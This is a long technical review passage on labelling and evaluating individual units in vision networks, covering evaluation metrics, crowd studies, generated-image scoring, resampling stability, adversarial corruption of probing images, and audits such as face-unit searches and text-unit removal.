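The average was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". As a baseline, Oikarinen and Weng also gave ten units in each layer a random word from the list. These words averaged 2.61, although a random word should almost never fit. The two researchers attribute the high score to noise in the ratings. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored about one point better than random words. Even careful raters often disagree. In the smaller study used to set CLIP-Dissect's cutoff score, the two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and opposite answers for only 2.4%.

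### What the top images leave out

A bigger problem, common to most crowd studies of labels, is that the workers see only images on which the unit fires. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all ten images as well as "dog" does, so hiring more workers would not reveal that "animal" is too broad.

The top ten images are also a narrow sample of what activates a unit. For their most interpretable units, Oikarinen and Weng looked at random images from further down the ranking. The descriptions tended to fit images from the top 0.1%, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Colour labels fit these lower-ranked images better than object labels did. The mismatch arises partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of each class among its 50,000, so a unit that detected one class perfectly would run out of matching images after the top 0.1%.

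### Comparing an activation vector with a concept vector

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues express nearly all published checks in the same form. For a unit *k*, a description *t* and a set of images, they compare two vectors:

- The activation vector, *a<sub>k</sub>*, holds the unit's activation on each image.
- The concept vector, *c<sub>t</sub>*, holds the probability that each image shows the concept.

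Checking a description then means computing a score *s(a<sub>k</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>)*. Studies differ in the metric they use as *s*, the images they use, whether they score whole images or pixels, and where they get the concept vector *c<sub>t</sub>*. It can come from dataset labels, people, a model such as SigLIP, or the prompts used to generate images.

Several metrics first turn both vectors into zeros and ones. Let *B(a<sub>k</sub>)* be 1 for images among the unit's highest activations, and let *B(c<sub>t</sub>)* be 1 for images with a concept probability of at least 0.5. With ‖·‖<sub>1</sub> counting the ones in a vector, two of the metrics are

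$$\text{recall}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1}$$

Recall is the share of activating images that show the concept. Precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit. Some papers, including *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, swap the two names. IoU works as in network dissection, but counts images instead of pixels.

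Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images and a unit that fires only on pets.

| | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
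| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating images show animals, but its precision is only 0.5 because three of the six animals leave the unit inactive. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, but each misses part of what the unit detects. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other descriptions. Asking people about the top images measures recall, so "animal" would score perfectly.

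Most mistakes in real labels make the label too specific or too broad. The label "trains" is too specific for a unit that also responds to dogs, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that fires only on flying birds. A label is also too broad if it names a feature, such as grass, that all the exemplars happen to share but that doesn't activate the unit by itself.

### Testing the metrics

A sound metric should give a correct label a higher score than a label that is too specific or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, both of which start with units whose best concept is known from labelled data.

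1. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive entry of the concept vector with a probability of 0.5, which imitates a label that is too specific.
2. The extra-labels test is the earlier check that doubles the number of images marked as showing the concept, which imitates a label that is too broad.

The score should fall in both cases. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. They did this for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. A metric passes if the share exceeds 90% in all tests. The table gives the results for real units.

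| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC for telling concept images from others | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
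| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

F1 combines precision and recall as the *F* in BERTScore does. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Only these five of the 18 metrics clearly passed. Two others, including weighted PMI, gave mixed results, and the other 11 failed.

Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show dogs, five of them spaniels, and a unit has an activation of 1 on the dog images and 0 on the rest. The label "spaniel" has an IoU of 0.5. But its AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it, is 9,990/9,995, or 0.9995, because only the five other dog images activate the unit as much as a spaniel image does. The mean activation difference, which subtracts the average activation on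 images without the concept from the average on images with it, is also 0.9995. AUC and the mean activation difference are both 1 for "dog", so they barely distinguish a correct label from one that misses half the dogs.

Bills and colleagues used top and random inputs to test their descriptions of language-model units, so the failure of correlation on such samples matters for those descriptions. If a concept and the extra labels each cover 0.2% of the inputs, a random draw of 25 inputs has only about a 5% chance of including one with an extra label. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why another group found low F1 scores for some of the highest-scoring descriptions.

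Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also tried the metrics on units with known concepts, such as output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at .877, followed by cosine similarity (.867), AUPRC (.841), and IoU and F1 (both .814). Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, scored .804, just below IoU. The mean activation difference scored .695 and recall .672. Cosine similarity also depends heavily on a unit's average activation. Correlation is the safer default because it subtracts that average first.

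### Scoring descriptions on generated images

*CoSy* offers a way to test a label when nobody has images annotated with that concept. It has three steps.

1. Generate images from the label with a text-to-image model.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each of these images, and on a control set of natural images like those the network learned from.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

If *A*<sub>0</sub> holds the *n* control activations and *A*<sub>1</sub> the *m* activations on generated images, the two scores are

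$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\sigma(A_0)}$$

Here MAD is the mean activation difference (generated minus control) divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the generated images give 3 and 4. The generated image has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.75. The means are 3.5 and 2, and the standard deviation is 2.16, so MAD is about 0.69. If the generated images gave 30 and 40 instead, AUC would rise to its maximum of 1, while MAD would rise to about 15.

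The developers checked the procedure on 50 output units from each of four networks. Average AUCs were .98 to .99 for the correct class names and .44 to .49 for random ones. Prompts for a close-up worked well for objects, but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes, so the wording should suit the network. Generated images activated the output units slightly more than natural images of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

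Three labelling methods were scored on 50 hidden units near the end of each of six networks. INVERT assigns each unit the labelled concept with the highest AUC on the probing images.

| Network | MILAN (AUC / MAD) | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | .61 / 0.69 | .93 / 3.85 | .93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | .44 / −0.08 | .95 / 4.98 | .96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | .53 / 0.12 | .78 / 1.29 | .89 / 1.67 |
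| DINO, ImageNet | .59 / 0.37 | .95 / 4.59 | .73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | .56 / 0.44 | .82 / 2.52 | .85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | .65 / 1.11 | .92 / 3.73 | .94 / 3.54 |

INVERT has or shares the highest AUC on five of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five. The developers acknowledge that AUC may favour INVERT because INVERT maximises AUC. MILAN scores far lower, often close to chance. In a separate comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18, FALCON also had AUCs around .5, and all the methods tended to do worse in early layers.

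The sanity tests give more reason to doubt the high scores than the low ones. AUC and MAD do detect labels that are too broad, so MILAN's poor results are evidence against its labels, though the image generator may be partly responsible because labels such as "similar patterns" or "nothing" give it little to depict. A high score shows only that images fitting the label activate the unit. If a unit responds to all dogs, images generated from "spaniel" will activate it as strongly as images generated from "dog", and the procedure doesn't test what else activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to generated images in general, because the prompts label only those images as showing the concept.

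The same caution applies to MAIA's lead over MILAN, LINE's AUC of .95 and the comparisons of contrastive labels on generated images. These results show that the labels name something the units respond to, but they don't show whether the labels are complete or which of two high-scoring methods covers more of what a unit does.

Newer methods still use this kind of check. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIEVE, which proposes several concepts for a unit, generates images of each, and measures the activation rate, the share of those images on which the unit fires strongly. For one unit, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, so SIEVE would reject the second. On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same 3,000 words.

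However, SIEVE filters its concepts with the same measure, which accounts for part of this lead. On output units, where the class names provide an independent standard, SIEVE's labels were only slightly closer to the correct name than CLIP-Dissect's (.455 against .446). Activation rate is also a form of precision and has the same limitation. It is useful for discarding wrong labels, as Ji and colleagues do, but less useful for ranking methods.

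### Asking people about all the images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran a crowd study with correlation as the metric:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each vector. Calculating it exactly requires someone to judge whether each image shows the concept. With 50,000 images, three workers per image and $0.004 per answer, that costs $600 for a single label.

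The obvious way to save money is to ask about a random sample, but most concepts are too rare for this. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 90 has only about a 9% chance of including even one of them. The team used importance sampling instead, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. SigLIP first makes a rough estimate of the concept vector. With *ā<sub>i</sub>* and *c̄<sub>i</sub>* as the activation and SigLIP's estimate for image *i*, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of picking the image is

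$$q_i\propto\left|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i+0.001\right|$$

This sampling method favours images that activate the unit and probably show the concept. An image that is 20 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts one-twentieth as much in the estimate, so the estimate is not biased towards such images. In the team's tests, the method needed about one-thirtieth as many answers as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

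The other problem is mistakes by the workers. The team had nine workers judge each of 300 images for five units with unambiguous concepts, such as lizards, and found an error rate of 13%. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, that would produce about 6,500 false positives and only 43 or 44 true ones. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to work out how likely an image is to show the concept, given the answers. If the probability before anyone answers is *π*, the error rate is *η*, and *α* of *m* workers say yes, the probability afterwards is

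$$P=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

If two workers both say yes, a starting probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.31, because two mistakes are more likely than such a rare concept. A starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.98. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

The team tried starting with a probability of 0.01 for every image and with SigLIP's estimate for each image. Using SigLIP's estimates cut the number of answers needed by about a factor of five. The fixed value did about as well as a majority vote, so the reduction comes from SigLIP's estimates and not from Bayes' rule alone.

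Checking a label with two workers and 90 images cost $0.72, or $720 for 1,000 labels. The team says this would otherwise have cost $108,000 (720 × 30 × 5), which appears to be the cost of the same accuracy without the two improvements. Having three workers judge every image for every label would have cost about $600,000. At $0.72 per label, the expected error was about 12% of the true correlation when using SigLIP's starting probabilities and 16% when using the fixed starting probability.

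### Which methods came out ahead

The team first scored a wider range of methods automatically, using concept vectors from SigLIP, and then selected the five best methods that give a unit a single concept or description. Linear Explanations, which normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, was limited to one. The study covered 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks. The table gives the average correlations.

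| Network and starting probability | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed | .178 | .150 | .122 | .126 | .158 |
| ResNet-50, SigLIP | .211 | .182 | .131 | .164 | .166 |
| ViT-B/16, fixed | .151 | .123 | .094 | .077 | .067 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | .238 | .186 | .152 | .121 | .090 |
| Average | .195 | .160 | .125 | .122 | .120 |

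Linear Explanations ranks first in every row, and CLIP-Dissect ranks second overall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations does best because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to fit all of a unit's activations. They attribute the weaker results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect to overly specific descriptions and to quality that varies a lot from unit to unit.

The ranking is more certain than the size of Linear Explanations' lead. Linear Explanations chose its concepts with SigLIP, so the rows that use SigLIP's starting probabilities may favour it. On the ViT, it leads CLIP-Dissect by .052 with those probabilities but by .028 with the fixed value, where each score has a standard error of .016 to .018. On the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is only .020 behind with the fixed value. The team also used ImageNet's validation images to produce the labels and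 to score them, except where a method required its own dataset. This probably helps the method that fits all the activations on those images, although overfitting should be limited with 50,000 images and a single concept.

The researchers who ran the study had created several of the methods it tested. Oikarinen and Weng developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, and three of the study's four authors had worked on Describe-and-Dissect. This doesn't invalidate the results, and Describe-and-Dissect came last on average. But the same laboratory also developed the sanity tests that led to the choice of correlation, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The team also replaced the language models in two methods, using Llama 3.1 8B in Describe-and-Dissect and GPT-4o in MAIA, so the original versions might score differently.

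CLIP-Dissect is ahead of INVERT here, whereas in *CoSy* INVERT had a clear lead on the same type of network, a ViT-B/16, though in a different layer. This reversal would be expected if AUC had made INVERT look better than it is. All the correlations are low, however. Even the highest average, .195, corresponds to about 4% of the variation in activation. Workers' errors partly explain the low correlations.

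The ranking may not hold elsewhere. The team expects that network dissection, which didn't make the final five, might do better on early layers or scene classifiers, where Broden's concepts fit better. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect might do better on sparse-autoencoder features, which the top images represent more fully. Crowd workers can't judge specialist concepts reliably, so a study of medical networks would need experts.

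### Whether the label survives a new sample of images

A label that scores well on one set of images can score lower than another label on a different set. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats labelling a unit as the inverse of training a network. Training picks the network that best fits human labels on a sample of images, while labelling picks the concept that best fits the unit on a sample. The mathematics used to analyse training can therefore also bound how far the chosen concept is from the best one available.

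Suppose *r(δ)* is a margin of error that a concept's measured score exceeds with a probability of at most *δ*. For a list of |*C*| concepts, using *δ*/|*C*| for each makes the margin hold for all of them at once. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen concept *ĉ* then satisfies

$$\mathrm{sim}(\hat c)\;\ge\;\mathrm{sim}(c^*)-2\,r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right),\qquad r_{\text{accuracy}}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

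where *c*\* is the best concept on the list and sim is the score that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. With 50,000 images, 20,000 concepts and *δ* = 0.05, the margin for accuracy is about 0.012, so the chosen concept is within 0.024 of the best.

Accuracy is a poor metric because it fails both sanity tests. For IoU, *n* becomes the number of images on which the unit fires or the concept appears. If that number is 500, the chosen concept's IoU could be 0.23 lower than the best concept's, a gap too wide to be useful for most units. More images that show the concept, or a shorter list of concepts, would narrow the gap.

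The guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes that the images are drawn independently from the population of interest, and it takes the concept vector as given. If CLIP consistently confuses two concepts, a larger sample will make the wrong label more stable.

The researchers also propose a practical procedure that works with any labelling method.

1. Draw as many images as the probing set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
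2. Label the unit with this new set, and repeat the process 100 times.
3. Count how often each concept wins. Starting with the most frequent, collect concepts until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

For example, if "signage" wins 60 of 100 runs, "slogan" 25 and "poster" 11, the result is a set of those three concepts. If the correct concept were not among them, it could have won at most four runs, which would be very unlikely if each run had a good chance of finding it. The formal guarantee therefore requires the correct concept to be on the list of candidates and to outscore every other concept by a minimum margin. Users can't check this margin for a hidden unit. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images.

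The researchers applied the procedure to CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, using Broden's images and concepts for both. The table shows how often the most frequent label came up and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9%, 3.1 labels | 79.2%, 2.1 labels |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2%, 5.9 labels | 91.3%, 1.3 labels |
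| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7%, 5.6 labels | 27.8%, 7.0 labels |

Network dissection's labels are more stable on two of the networks but much less stable on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. A stable label can also be wrong. Its labels are most stable on the ViT-B/16, but those for another layer of that type of network had an average correlation of only .03 in the automatic scoring before the crowd study.

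Resampling takes little compute for CLIP-Dissect, which can reuse its saved vectors and activations. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time. With 20,000 words, they more than doubled it, from about 278 seconds to 626.

### Small changes to the images

Labels can also change when the probing images barely change. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probing images and reran network dissection and MILAN. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed the labels of up to 28% of the units in deeper layers.

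For MILAN, they used BERTScore, which is 1 for identical text, to measure how similar the descriptions were before and after the noise. The network was a VGG-16 scene classifier.

| Layer | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (second convolution) | .936 | .892 | .843 |
| Last convolution | .886 | .832 | .742 |

Some of the label changes may be harmless. If two concepts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and MILAN may word the same idea differently. The noise also passes through the network being studied, so a unit's activations may themselves change. Still, a user who relabels a layer using slightly noisier photographs should expect some different labels.

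Deliberate changes to the probing images are far more effective. Srivastava and colleagues calculated small pixel changes that lower a unit's activation where its current concept appears and raise it where a chosen target concept appears. They could change the labels of more than 80% of units by altering less than 10% of the images, and the alterations were too small for people to notice. In one case, they changed a unit's label from buses to beds. They imagine a company that supplies an auditor with altered probing images to hide a biased unit. An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting the images independently. The study predates most of the newer methods and tested neither CLIP-Dissect nor Linear Explanations, so their resistance to such changes is unknown.

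### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following order for anyone who plans to rely on a set of labels.

1. Before labelling, set aside images from the same source for the final check. Oikarinen and colleagues advise keeping the two sets separate, because a label chosen for its fit to certain images will look better on them than it should.
2. Try the whole process on the output units, whose class names are known. If the labels or the metric fail there, the results for hidden units are not worth reading.
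3. Label the hidden units, then repeat the labelling on resampled images. Treat a unit whose label keeps changing between unrelated concepts as unlabelled. If the competing labels are close in meaning, a broader term may cover them.
4. Obtain a concept vector for the held-out images. Dataset annotations are best where they exist. Otherwise, use a model other than the one that chose the labels, and have people check a sample.
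5. Calculate the correlation over all the held-out images, or estimate it with importance sampling. Then look at recall and precision together. High recall with low precision suggests that the label is too broad, and the reverse suggests that it is too specific.
6. Score random labels in exactly the same way. Random words from the list give the easiest baseline. Labels swapped between units in the same layer give a harder one, because they show whether a label fits its own unit better than it fits the neighbours.
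7. For the labels that matter most, generate or collect images of the concept and of its closest alternatives. For a unit labelled "spaniel", that means other dogs as well as spaniels.

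## Using the descriptions to audit and edit a network

Once a network's units have descriptions, a person can search the units by text, for instance to find every one that responds to faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes three experiments of this kind, and later studies add more. The experiments differ in how much their results depend on correct descriptions and in whether anyone checked the units by hand.

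### Removing units by the grammar of their descriptions

In the first experiment, Hernandez and colleagues asked which kinds of unit a classifier needs most. They used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then scored each description on seven properties: one count each for nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions, the description's length, the depth of its grammatical structure, and the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words. For each property, they removed units from the highest score down, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy after every step. They also ran five trials in which they removed units in random order.

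Accuracy fell much faster when the units whose descriptions had the most adjectives or prepositions were removed first than when units were removed at random or by the number of nouns in their descriptions. The paper concludes that units for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important. Removing units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, reduced accuracy less than removing random units.

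The random trials show that the damage depended on which units were removed, but they don't control for depth. Descriptions with adjectives were most common in early layers, those with prepositions in the middle, and those with very different words in late layers. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 units and its last block has 512, so a step of about 20 units could remove almost a third of the first layer but only 4% of the last block. Damage to an early layer also affects every layer after it. The "adjective" units may therefore matter partly because of their position. Removing the same number of units from each layer at random would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a trial.

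Many errors in the descriptions don't matter here because this analysis uses only their grammar. For example, the description of one of the first units removed for its verbs mistook all brass instruments for flutes, but that error doesn't change the number of verbs. However, the grammar also reflects the captioner's habits, such as its overuse of adjectives. The result therefore supports claims about units that MILAN describes with adjectives better than claims about units that detect attributes.

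The team also followed up one unit whose MILAN description mentioned both animals and vehicles. The unit had strong connections to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The mention of both categories suggested that adding a vehicle to an image could make the network predict an animal. When the team pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian. The test used one hand-picked unit and three background photographs, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often such predictions succeed.

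### Searching for units that respond to faces

Some researchers blur faces in training photographs to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues examined 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and the same models trained on the ordinary version. MILAN described the same subset of units in both groups. The team searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every matching unit by hand. The exemplars all came from unblurred photographs, so that a unit could respond to a face if it had learned to.

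They found 213 units selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred images, or about 18 and 12 per network. Blurring reduced the number by a third. Some of the remaining units appeared to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces, though not only to them.

Inspection lets a person discard false matches, such as the units for dog noses that a search for "nose" will also find. But nobody inspected the units without a matching word, so a face unit that MILAN labelled "athletes" would be missing from the counts. The comparison holds only if MILAN misses a similar share of face units in both groups. If it found 80% of them in the ordinary networks but 60% in the others, the true totals would be about 266 and 237, and blurring would have removed only 11% of the face units. Inspecting a random sample of the unmatched units would give an estimate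 of how many the search missed.

The audit shows that training on blurred images can still produce units that fire on faces. The team didn't remove any of these units and measure the effect, so we don't know whether the classifiers use them in their decisions. The evidence for demographic preferences also comes only from the units' top images. Measuring activations on a balanced set of portraits would test those preferences better.

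### Removing units that respond to text

The third experiment edited a network. Hernandez and colleagues built a dataset of ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and printed the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of these images. The 1,000 test images all had a randomly chosen class name there, which was usually wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on this data reached 69.9% accuracy on images without misleading text but only 58.8% on the test images.

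To find the units responsible, the team took these steps.

1. Describe 1,024 units with MILAN and select those whose description contains "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300.
2. Remove each selected unit on its own and record how much accuracy falls on validation images, which resemble the training images.
3. Remove the selected units one after another, starting with those that mattered least in step 2.

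| Units removed | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 13 text units | 63.7% |
| 8 text units, with the number chosen on validation images | 61.9% |
| Units of any kind, in the same order of importance | Less than 59.8% |

The last row is the control. Removing unimportant units can slightly improve a network by itself, so the team applied the same ordering to all the units, whatever their descriptions. The gain was less than one point, so the order of removal alone can't explain the 4.9-point gain from removing text units, and the descriptions contributed to it.

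The 3.1-point gain from removing eight units is the better guide to practical use, because choosing to remove 13 required looking at accuracy on the misleading test images, which a user would not normally have. Most of the 11-point loss remained in both cases. The gains amount to 49 and 31 test images from a single trained network, so repeating the experiment on several networks would show how stable they are.

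The order in which units were removed may have limited the gain. About half of the validation images carried a correct class name, so a unit that recognized names well would have helped on them. Step 2 would then rank that unit as important, and step 3 would leave it until late. The procedure first removes the text units the network needs least, which are not necessarily the ones that mislead it most.

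Unlike in the face audit, the paper doesn't report that anyone inspected the 300 units by hand. The edit works if enough of the removed units carry the misleading information, even if some labels are wrong. The result therefore supports using the descriptions to select a group of units, but it doesn't confirm any single unit's label, and the edit tested only 13 of the 300. A stricter control would remove units with unrelated descriptions that are equally unimportant and come from the same layers.

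### Similar labels on strongly connected units

Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect's labels to study the connections between units. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer has a weight to each of the 1,000 output units, which makes about 2 million weights. They measured how similar in meaning each hidden unit's label was to the name of each output class, then checked whether pairs with larger weights had more similar labels.

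Larger weights tended to connect hidden units to classes with more similar meanings, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.120 over all the weights and 0.258 over the 50,000 largest, corresponding to about 1.4% and 6.7% of the variation. The p-values were below 10<sup>−300</sup>, but with this many pairs even a very weak correlation is statistically significant. The pattern was clearest for the three largest weights in the layer, which connected hidden units to classes with nearly the same meaning.

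Oikarinen and Weng conclude that individual hidden units already represent certain classes quite completely. The evidence supports this for a few units with very large weights, but for a typical unit, the weight gives almost no information about the label. Wrong labels would tend to lower the correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. However, CLIP-Dissect labels a unit by the images that activate it, and a large positive weight makes two units more likely to be active on the same images. Their labels should therefore be somewhat similar even if the hidden unit detects only a background that often appears with the class.

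### Concepts in a model trained on one child's experience

Labels can also help to show what a model has learned. CVCL resembles CLIP but was trained on recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings provided about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether CVCL's image encoder had learned to recognise things that the transcripts never name, such as rugs.

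They labelled the network's units with CLIP-Dissect, using 30,427 words and photographs of single objects on white backgrounds. For each object class, they took the unit that best matched the class name. They then showed the network four photographs, one of them from that class, and chose the photograph that activated the unit most. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | Training data | Classes named in the transcripts | Other classes |
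|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | The child's video and the speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| DINO | The same video without speech | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | Images and text from the internet | 91.6% | 88.7% |

CVCL did almost as well on classes missing from the transcripts as on the others. The DINO result supports the same conclusion, since that network learned from the video alone. On the named classes, using CVCL's own text encoder to choose the photograph gave the right answer only 36.2% of the time, so the image encoder apparently contains information that the text encoder does not use. However, the two methods may not cover exactly the same classes, because the unit-based method works only for classes whose names have been assigned to a unit.

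The accuracy figures are probably too high, because Ke and colleagues used the same collection of object photographs to label the units and to test them. The method also covered slightly less than half of the 200 classes, and the scores leave out the rest. Their appendix lists 31 covered classes whose names appear in the transcripts and 49 whose names don't.

In a version of CVCL with random weights, whose convolutional layers had learned nothing, CLIP-Dissect still gave units the names of about 28% of the classes. A unit labelled "rug" is therefore very weak evidence that a network recognises rugs. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are spurious, and they used the classification test to check them. New photographs taken in ordinary rooms would make that check more convincing.

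They also found that adults estimate they learned the words missing from the transcripts at 6.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 for the other words. They take this as a sign that visual understanding comes before the words. But parents tend to use simple words with a small child, so one would expect the missing words to be words people learn later, regardless of what the model had learned.

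### Labelling the parts of CLIP

CLIP supplies the labels in many of these methods, but researchers also want to understand CLIP itself. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies versions of CLIP that use a ResNet as the image encoder. The outputs of the last convolutional layer's units pass through a set of attention heads, each of which combines information from across the image differently. The image vector is exactly the sum of the contributions from every pairing of a unit with a head. Each contribution lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so researchers can compare it directly with a word's vector.

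In one application, they tracked how a collection of car photographs changed by year. They took the five pairs closest to "yellow" and measured the share of the image vector that these pairs contributed. This share correlated at 0.85 with the true proportion of yellow cars, and the same procedure for "convertible" gave 0.71. Because the true proportions were known, they could confirm that the labels had led to useful pairs. A user tracking something without annotations would have to trust the labels or annotate a sample.

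They also used the pairs to mark which pixels belong to which class, and reached a mean IoU of 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method on the same network. This took 20,000 pairs per class; with only the 100 pairs closest to the class name, the score was 20.0%, so the best-matching labels alone were not enough. A description can also miss what makes a pair distinctive. One pair responded mostly to clothing with butterflies on it, but its description contained "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies" and did not mention clothes.

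*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) labels parts of CLIP without any probing images. The method splits the weights of each attention head into separate directions and describes each direction with a few phrases, such as "pink red" and "red telephone". A user can strengthen or weaken a direction by changing the weights, and the team reports that such edits improve performance without retraining. The labels can't inherit the biases of a probing set, but they describe what a head can add to the image vector, and how much it actually adds also depends on the image.

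### When a well-labelled feature has little effect

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good label predicts what happens when someone changes a feature's activation. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder and labelled the features with CLIP-Dissect, using Broden's concepts. They measured how well each label fit with CLIP-Dissect's similarity score.

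For the intervention, they used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images it receives through CLIP's encoder. They gave it a plain white image, set one feature to a fixed value and asked it to say in exactly one word what the image showed. The closer the answer was in meaning to the feature's label, the higher the feature's steering score. The table divides the features at the average of each score.

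| | Steering below average | Steering above average |
|---|---|---|
| Label fit below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Label fit above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the features whose labels fit well, 49% had above-average steering scores, compared with 41% of the rest. A well-fitting label therefore raises the chance of effective steering only a little. Some of the failures may be due to the labels, because a feature that changes the answer to something other than its label gets a low score. Either way, a user who wants to add a concept can't rely on the labels to find a feature that will do it.

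Kulkarni and colleagues responded by removing the features with the lowest combined scores and training new ones for concepts the user specifies. On average, this raised label fit by 32.1% and steering by 14.5%. Part of this improvement is expected because they used the same two measures to choose which features to remove.

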